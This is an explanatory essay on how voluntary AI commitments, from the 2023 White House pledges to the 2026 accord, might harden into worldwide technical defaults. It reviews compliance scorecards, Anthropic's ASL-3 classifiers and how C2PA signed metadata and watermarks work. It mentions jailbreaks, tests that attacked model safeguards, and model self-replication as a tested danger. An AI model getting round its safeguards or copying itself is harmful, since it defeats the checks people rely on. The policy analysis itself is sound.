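# How voluntary AI commitments become worldwide technical defaults, and whether they can be reversed

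## Voluntary AI commitments and the claim that they become permanent

Since July 2023, the largest AI companies have signed a series of voluntary public commitments about how they will build, test and release their systems. Governments arranged most of these as stopgaps while legislation was slow or absent. At most a few dozen firms signed them, but those firms' products reach users in nearly every country. So it matters whether commitments agreed in Washington or Seoul can end up built into software that people everywhere rely on, and whether anyone can still change them later.

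The marking of AI-generated pictures shows how this might happen. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would develop ways for people to tell when AI had made an image, video or sound recording. Under the text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the mark should identify the service or model that made the file but need not identify the user. The promise excludes written text and voices that listeners will easily recognise as an AI assistant's. Each of these choices could have been different. For example, a mark that named the user would help police trace fraudsters, but it would also help dictatorships trace satirists. If the companies build the marks as described, and camera makers, newsrooms and social networks write software to read them, a newspaper in Nairobi will depend on a format that a few American firms and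 officials settled. Changing the format would then mean persuading everybody who reads it to change as well.

### Pledges, frameworks, codes and defaults

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company about how it will build or release AI, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. Unlike a breach of contract, breaking a promise to the White House does not by itself allow anyone to sue the company. Other laws may still apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, can act against deceptive statements, and a company that advertises safety testing it does not do may be making one.

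Commitments labelled "voluntary" are not always optional in practice. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finalised an unpublished "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A rough test is whether a company that declines can go on releasing models much as before. If it can't, the commitment is effectively a mandate.

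A *safety framework* is a company's own published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it alone. A commitment is a promise to outsiders, usually in words shared with competitors. The two are easy to confuse because companies often commit to having a framework.

A *code of practice* is a written set of measures, usually drafted with a public body, that companies may sign to show how they meet a broader duty. The duty applies whether or not they sign, and in this respect a code is closer to regulation than the other documents are.

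A *technical default* is a setting, format or behaviour that a product has unless someone deliberately changes it. For example, if an image generator marks its output unless the user turns the mark off, the mark is a default. It becomes a mandate if a parliament forbids turning it off.

*Hardening* is the process by which a voluntary practice becomes difficult to depart from, through law, contracts, shared infrastructure or habit. Codification, which means writing a practice into law, is only one of these routes; a file format, for example, can harden without any law requiring it.

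### The White House commitments

The White House text contains eight commitments, and much of what came later borrows from it. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
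- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of signatures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies using public evidence, and the average score was 53%.

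The companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. There is no end date or scheduled review, so if no legislature or agency acts, the commitments continue indefinitely. The wording also doesn't specify whose regulations count. A European law on the same subjects might end the commitments everywhere, only in Europe, or not at all. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments formally stayed in place even after President Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on them, was rescinded.

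The second detail is the scope, which changed within two months. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, covered models more powerful than the best one the signing company itself had produced. Under the July wording, a company could release a series of models slightly weaker than GPT-4 and none would be covered, while the September wording covers each new best model. The scope probably changed because several of the September signatories were not building frontier models, so any commitments limited to the July scope would have required almost nothing of them.

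The word "current" is ambiguous in both versions. If it refers to the date of signing, nearly every major release was covered within a year or two. If the reference date shifts over time, the July version only ever applies to whichever company is ahead at the moment.

While the scope widened, some of the details became less strict. The July companies committed to giving significant attention to a list of dangers when testing, and the September text added "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also made information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. Neither version makes clear whether the first seven companies adopted the new wording. These edits are small, but they show that officials and companies could revise the commitments quickly while they existed only as text.

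Officials also changed how they described the commitments. In July 2023 they called them only a first step towards binding obligations. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action" and listed twenty countries that the administration had consulted, including Japan, Germany, Kenya and the Philippines. When Apple joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) spoke of "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones". Press releases are poor evidence of anything except mood, but the wording did shift from presenting the commitments as a temporary step to presenting them as a lasting foundation.

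### From Seoul to Dumfries House

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

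The new part of the Seoul text concerns severe risks. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do as a model approached them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. There is no penalty for breaking these promises, and a company's approach "may evolve" provided that the company publishes an update with its reasons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

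The older part of the Seoul text is better evidence on whether voluntary commitments become permanent. The signatories also affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", which the text lists as the eight White House items, in the same order and nearly the same words. Only ten months earlier, seven American companies had made these promises to their own government, and the list was meant to hold until regulation arrived. Now companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China were endorsing them as the way careful developers behave. However, only the wording had spread, and a company can endorse wording without changing any code.

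The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the only one of the five pledges backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies are not fined for refusing, but Meta still has to meet the duties in the Act that the code helps signatories to satisfy.

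American policy then returned to voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to make sure that the models do not break into other systems, and to have internal teams, outside auditors and board committees check those controls. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

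Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the document states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation arrived, whereas the 2026 accord sets no end. In its closing lines, quoted in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time but commit to them "regardless of whether this is required".

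Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Because that legislation may never pass, the accord could last a long time. Some observers would be content with that. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways and sees it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

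*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed in December 2026 on deadlines for the accord. The deadlines are the end of that month for internal teams and outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for controls and board committees. It is unknown what happens to a company that misses them.

The most recent pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, dates from the same month. It grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles are general, such as that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should keep control of it. LaCasse reports that it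 is unclear whether they bind anyone. It would be hard to derive a product setting from them, whereas the 2023 sentence about what a watermark should contain is close to a specification. If pledges do become defaults, specific ones seem more likely to do so than general ones.

### The claim, in four premises

The claim that voluntary commitments become permanent runs together several things that could be true or false separately. Spelled out, it has four premises.

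1. **Pledges change products.** Companies do something because they promised it that they would not have done anyway. This is harder to show than it looks, because some signatories were red-teaming their models before anyone asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made any difference.
2. **The changes spread worldwide as defaults.** A feature built to satisfy officials in one capital ships to users everywhere, and other firms copy it or build on it.
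3. **The defaults become so costly to change that they persist even when better options exist.** The last clause carries the weight. A practice that survives because it works well is no cause for complaint.
4. **All this happens before anyone with authority to change the defaults has reviewed them.** Much depends on who counts. A company that revises its own safety framework and publishes its reasons has conducted a review of a kind, though users in other countries had no part in it.

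The claim is true only if all four premises are. Suppose the first has a 70% chance of being true, and each later one has a 70% chance given those before it. The chance that all four are true is then about 24%, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how four plausible premises can lead to an unlikely conclusion, and why evidence for one premise, such as a feature's quick spread, does little to support the claim unless the others hold too. The claim may also be true of some commitments and not others. For example, image marks could satisfy all four premises while risk thresholds fail the first.

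The worry has some credible support. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They are discussing public policy in general, and applying the point to company pledges requires further argument, because a company can, in principle, drop a pledge at any time.

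### The rival claim

That ease of exit also leads to the opposite worry, which is older and probably more common, that companies abandon or ignore pledges too readily for the pledges to lock anything in. When the first seven companies signed, O'Brien and Miller quoted James Steyer, founder of the children's media group Common Sense Media, as saying that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Some signatories agree that promises are not enough. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* quotes with approval Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued at a meeting of government AI safety institutes that testing had to become mandatory because otherwise "there's nothing to really verify or ensure" that companies follow their own plans.

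The rival claim contradicts the first and third premises. If companies sign and then carry on as before, the first premise is false and there is no new practice to spread. If they change their products but reverse the changes when a competitor pulls ahead, the third is false. Wang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the second. They argue that voluntary measures are less likely than binding ones to move markets and reorganise supply chains, so practices that need many firms to act together may never start.

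The two claims contradict each other less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. The claim about permanence concerns the technical default, while the other concerns the promise, and either can outlast the other. A company might withdraw its promise to mark images but keep marking them because newsrooms and social networks have built software that expects the mark. Another might keep its name on a pledge for years after the team that carried it out has gone. Counting broken promises therefore cannot refute the claim about permanence, and a pledge that is still on a government website does not support it. It is more useful to observe what a product does after its maker no longer has the original reason for building it that way.

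## Whether pledges change what companies build

A company that signs a pledge can respond by publishing something, changing how its staff work, or changing the product. For example, a company that promises to stop its models from helping people make weapons might put a policy on its website, set up a team that tests each model and can delay a launch, or build a filter that blocks certain requests. Only a change to the product, such as the filter, can become a technical default, because only that ships to users.

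The first premise therefore holds only if the company built a component that it would not have built without the pledge. Researchers have mostly checked whether companies published evidence that they kept their promises, which is easier to measure.

### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

The most thorough study of this kind is still Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text, and scored each of the sixteen signatories yes or no on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

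Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. All four then discussed the other 117. They describe the 76% as substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the wording of the commitments evidently left a lot to judgement.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The overall average was 53%, though Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the conference version. The averages for each commitment are below, with a rough classification of what keeping each one would mostly produce.

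| Commitment | Average score | Mostly produces |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Components |
| Public reports on models | 64% | Documents |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Procedures |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Procedures |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Procedures |
| AI for large social problems | 35% | Outside projects |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Procedures |
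| Security of model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) | Procedures |

The two figures for weight security differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. The abstract's 17% matches a list of eleven companies at zero, including Palantir. The detailed score table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Weight security is the worst result of the eight under either figure.

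Companies scored highest on marking, the one commitment that calls mainly for components, which seems to support the first premise. Eight of the sixteen companies make no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points anyway, but the other eight still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. However, six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the industry group behind the main provenance standard, so they may well have planned to mark images whatever the White House asked.

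### One indicator, from promise to score

The promise on weight security includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this phrase into an indicator, which a company meets only if it shows publicly that access to the weights is limited to authorised staff who need them for their work. Statements about access to data or code do not count. Anthropic scored 0 because it described tools for managing access in its safety framework but did not specifically say that it restricted access to the weights.

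That zero probably doesn't reflect Anthropic's actual practice. On a neighbouring indicator the company scored 1, partly because it had announced two-party controls, which stop any one person from acting alone, specifically to protect model weights. A company that does this is unlikely to let employees open the weights if they have no need to. But Anthropic had not stated that restriction in a public document. One sentence stating it would have brought the company's score to 25 points, tied with OpenAI for first place.

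Companies therefore score zero for actions they don't disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that fully disclosing how a company guards its weights could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

The method also errs in the other direction, because it gives a point for action that a company had already planned. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies need to describe a model's abilities in order to sell it. The automated search for extra evidence covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and eighteen months before Apple did, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before promising to do it.

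A company can also earn a point for a practice that is of little use. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, as promised, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave all three the point for including AI systems in such programmes. This looks like proxy compliance, which means meeting the visible requirement without doing enough to reduce the harm.

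A company's score measures how far the company has shown in public that it does what it promised. This is worth knowing, and the method is a reasonable way to measure it. But the pledge may have achieved more or less than the score indicates, so the method can't establish the first premise.

### Whether they would have acted anyway

Knowing what a pledge changed requires knowing what the company would have done without it, but nobody can observe this counterfactual directly. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing companies that signed with similar companies that did not, measuring both groups before and after the pledge.

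Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories follow 30% of the listed practices before signing and 60% afterwards, while similar companies that never sign go from 25% to 45%. The signatories gained 30 points and the others gained 20. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, the pledge accounts for the extra 10 points. Wang and colleagues measured only one of these four quantities, the signatories' level after signing.

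The other three would be hard to get for the White House commitments. Most of the large American developers signed, with xAI the obvious exception, so there are few companies to compare them with. The companies signed in groups on different dates, which offers a partial substitute. If signing matters, each group's practices should improve sharply after it signed. Nobody has published scores for successive dates that would show this.

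Wang and colleagues report that the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Signing early is a less likely explanation, because both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. The gap was wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Its six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The companies that scored well were already large developers with safety teams and a stake in appearing careful before anyone in Washington drafted the commitments.

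The dangers listed in the July 2023 pledge include a model's ability to copy itself, which a company worried mainly about bad publicity would be unlikely to test for on its own. If the pledge had shaped testing, tests for self-replication should be common. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly covered the whole list. Amazon had described repeated rounds of testing for safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness, but had shown nothing on self-replication. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it either, although Meta answered that it assessed models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Some companies may have run the test without disclosing it. Still, this is modest evidence against the premise, because the most distinctive part of the list seems to have had little influence outside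 two companies.

Internal records would be better evidence than any of this. A memo showing that a company postponed a launch because a promised safeguard was not ready, even though the sales department wanted to go ahead, would nearly settle whether the pledge affected that launch. Companies rarely publish such memos.

### Scorecards for Seoul and the European code

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 probably led more companies to publish safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twenty signatories (sixteen original and four later) and twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones. The other nine companies, including Naver, G42 and Cohere, published theirs after the Seoul text had set a deadline.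 European legislation gave companies another reason to write them at about the same time, so the Seoul commitments may not account for the whole increase.

Eight signatories missed the target. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

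The existing frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Because these criteria may be harsh on a young industry, the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

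The details matter more here than the totals. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues grade what the documents commit companies to, which may differ from what the companies do. Their result still bears on the first premise. If a framework only says that a company may consider a safeguard, nobody can later tell whether the framework caused the safeguard, because the company would have kept its word with or without it.

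The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence under 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts assigned letter grades based on that evidence, and the institute averaged them on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic got a C+ (2.66), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01). Meta, Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got grades in the D range, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

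Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The index reports that Anthropic and Meta had published frameworks and substantially implemented them, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. It also reports that Z.ai and Mistral had published none more than a year after the deadline. Anthropic's rating rests on its own answer to a survey, and the Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims.

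Its grades allow a crude comparison. The two companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published nothing average 0.6, and the two that never signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.7. This is barely evidence, because each group has only two companies and the grades also depend on things unrelated to Seoul, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Still, nothing in the grades suggests that signing has any effect by itself.

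Outsiders could check the procedures more rigorously. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer might translate each loose commitment into specific controls and examine whether the company operates them, as auditors already do in finance. Such a review could replace the company's own account of its practices, but it would not show why the company follows them.

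The European code of practice offers a better comparison, because some large developers refused to sign it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3. Almost all of the difference came from one category, use and deployment, where signatories scored 63% and the others 47%. This gap probably reflects how the developers distribute their models and has little to do with the code. The signatories in the sample mostly sell access to their models and need usage policies for their customers, while many of the others release models for anyone to download. Signing made no visible difference on training data or computing costs.

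*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that scores varied widely among both signers and non-signers. IBM signed and scored high, AI21 Labs scored high without signing, and Mistral, the only company based in the European Union, scored lowest of those that signed the whole code.

Neither comparison includes scores from before the code existed. Finding no effect on public disclosure would not be very surprising anyway, because the code only encourages companies to publish their documentation, and signatories send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, where outsiders can't read them. The Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public dashboard that gathers test results relevant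 to the code, but its makers say it does not certify anyone as compliant.

There is also reason to think that signatories promised what they were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares each measure in a draft of the code's safety and security chapter with the published documents of more than a dozen companies, and finds relevant passages from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A code based on existing practice may still raise standards at companies that lag behind and keep the leading ones from lowering theirs, but signing it would probably change little at a leading company at first.

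### Anthropic's classifiers

Almost all of these scorecards grade companies' documents. Researchers can also test components directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attacked the safeguards of four released models and found large differences between companies that had all signed commitments at Seoul. Such a test shows how well a safeguard works, but not why the company built it. The best evidence for that is the company's own account of its decisions.

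Anthropic's safety framework of September 2023 required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability threshold. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In a post introducing the framework's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the framework "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". To comply with ASL-3, the company built classifiers that screen users' messages and the model's responses and block dangerous material. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

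This is much better evidence for the first premise than a high score is. It names a component, the rule that called for it and the date it went live. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that other hopes for the framework failed, for example that the thresholds would create agreement about the risks, which makes the post more credible than a list of successes would be. Tests could not show conclusively whether some models had passed a threshold, which gave the company an excuse to wait, but Anthropic says it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

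Testimony is weaker evidence than a comparison, however, because Anthropic cannot observe what it would have done without the framework. Its staff may sincerely misjudge what influenced their decisions. The company also had an interest in the answer, since it was defending such frameworks in the same post that announced a rewrite of its own.

Companies may have built filters because of worrying test results rather than because of their pledges. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Perhaps any company with such results would have built a filter, if only to reduce its legal risk. But the results might not have existed without pledges, since both the White House text and the companies' own frameworks called for testing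 on biological risks. In that case the pledges led to the tests, which led to the filters, and the two explanations are compatible. Telling them apart would require a developer that got equally worrying results but had no framework, to see whether it built a filter anyway. Such a developer is hard to find, because the companies that run these tests most thoroughly are largely the ones that have frameworks.

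The classifiers are evidence that a specific rule that a company writes for itself and ties to its own launches can lead it to add a component to a product. They are much weaker evidence that a promise to a government can do the same, because the White House commitments did not include a filter and the Seoul commitments came eight months after Anthropic had published its framework.

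## What a technical default is, shown by the marking of AI-generated content

The fifth White House commitment, on marking AI-generated sound and images, calls mainly for components. The marks are also fairly easy to check from outside, because anyone with suitable software can look for one in a file. This makes the commitment a good case for tracing how a promise is carried out in products and for defining what counts as a default.

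### Options, defaults, standards and mandates

Optional features and legal mandates resemble technical defaults but are distinct from them, and California's AI Transparency Act contains an example of each. According to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the act requires companies with popular image generators to offer users a visible label. The label is an optional feature for users because it appears only if they ask for it. The companies must also embed a hidden mark in every picture, whatever the user wants, so the hidden mark is a legal mandate.

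Cameras and phones come under the act in 2028. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires new devices to embed a hidden mark in photographs "by default". The same clause describes the mark as an option for the user, so photographers can presumably turn it off. A single setting can therefore involve both a mandate, which the manufacturer must follow, and a default, which applies when the user does nothing.

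A de facto standard is a practice that most of a market follows although no authority requires it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Nvidia designed CUDA alone, and at one point it was almost indispensable for training advanced models. A default belongs to one product, whereas a standard connects many. If a phone signs every photograph in a format that no other company reads, signing is the phone's default, but the format is not a standard. A format that every newsroom reads is a standard even if no camera uses it until the photographer switches it on.

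Whether something is a default also depends on who can change it. Suppose a company watermarks every picture its model makes and gives users no way to turn the watermark off. The watermark is a fixed part of the product for users, but it is still a default for the company, because its engineers could remove it in the next release if no law prevented them. The claim that commitments become permanent is mostly about defaults that only the company can change, where a few people at each company decide for all their users.

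### How signed metadata works

Wang and colleagues made an indicator for each of the fifth commitment's four parts: robust "provenance or watermarking" for audio, the same for visual content, tools for checking whether a company's own system made a file, and work with other companies and standards bodies on a common technical framework. Provenance and watermarking are different techniques, and the "or" let companies choose between them.

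Content provenance usually means signed metadata, a record attached to the file. The main format comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies market the records as "Content Credentials". For example, an AI company's image generator could attach Content Credentials to a picture it makes of a flooded street.

1. The generator writes a list of claims about the picture, for example that AI made it, which program did so and when.
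2. It calculates a *hash* of the picture, a number of fixed length that depends on every part of the data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The generator puts the hash in the record, which ties the claims to this picture and no other.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds, and attaches a certificate in which another organisation, a certificate authority, vouches that the key belongs to the company.
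4. It can also obtain a signed time-stamp. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the format, explains that the time-stamp lets software confirm later that the certificate was valid at the moment of signing, even if it has since expired.

A viewer's software then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, verifies the signature with the company's public key, and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on its *trust list*. If someone has altered the picture since it was signed, the hashes don't match, which C2PA describes as a signal of tampering. An editing program that supports the format can add its own signed record of what it changed, so the file accumulates a history.

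A successful check shows that the holder of a recognised certificate made these claims about exactly this file, but not that the claims are true. The record is also easy to lose, because it is stored alongside the picture and many programs drop it when they save a copy. A screenshot of the flooded street has no record and no sign that one ever existed.

### Whose signatures count

Anyone can create a key and sign a file with it, so the result of a check depends on whether the signer is on the trust list. If a small camera maker isn't on the list, viewers' software will show a warning that the signer is unrecognised, even when the maker has signed its photographs correctly. Web browsers also use trust lists to decide which websites are genuine.

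C2PA runs the main list itself. C2PA (2025) dates the official list to version 2.0 of its specification, in January 2024, and acknowledges that until recently the list was "internally maintained & unofficial". Applicants now join through a conformance programme, which C2PA soft-launched in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA, supply diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from its staff. An older, interim list stopped accepting certificates on 1 January 2026.

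C2PA says that an "Administering Authority" has vetted the listed products. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme, reports that participants in the first phase would themselves assert that they met the requirements, because auditing was complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly.

IPTC, which maintains technical standards for the news industry, also runs a trust list, the *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, which includes Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But most people never choose a trust list, just as they never choose which certificates their browser accepts. The list that comes with their software is therefore also a default, and it probably matters more than the file format. Several companies whose AI products carry these marks sit on C2PA's steering committee, so they have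 a say in the rules under which viewers' software will trust a newcomer.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a change to the content itself, too small for people to notice. For pictures, Google's SynthID uses one neural network to adjust the pixels and another to recognise the adjustment, including after cropping or compression. Because the signal is in the pixels, saving a copy of the file doesn't remove it.

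Text is harder to watermark because it has no spare pixels to adjust. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a list of plausible candidates. In a simplified watermarking scheme, a secret key divides the candidates at each step into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model is made slightly more likely to choose green ones. Readers can't see the pattern, but a detector with the same key can count the green tokens. SynthID's method for text is more elaborate but also depends on a secret key and a statistical bias.

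Ordinary text should be about half green. In a text of *n* tokens, the number of green tokens varies by chance around *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If the watermark raises the green share to 60%, the text has 0.1*n* more green tokens than the average for human-written text, which is 0.1*n* ÷ (√*n*/2) = 0.2√*n* standard deviations.

In a 1,000-token text, 60% green is 6.3 standard deviations above the share expected by chance, and fewer than one human-written text in a billion would reach it. In a 200-token text, it is 2.8 standard deviations above, and a detector that flagged every text at that level would wrongly flag about one human-written text in 350. At 50 tokens, one human-written text in ten would reach 60% green, which makes the test nearly useless.

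The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reflects this problem by calling for a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. It also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead.

Finding a watermark generally requires the matching detector, which the AI company or a partner controls. Signed metadata follows a public specification, so any programmer can write software to read it. It can also hold detailed claims, but it is easily lost. A watermark is more durable, although determined people can weaken or remove it. The main argument for using both techniques is that they fail in different circumstances.

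### Marking before and after the pledge

Work on both techniques began before the White House commitments. According to ImgKey, a website about provenance formats, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Arm, Intel and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. That was 29 months before the first seven companies signed. Google introduced SynthID for images in August 2023, less than six weeks after signing, so its researchers must have been working on it earlier.

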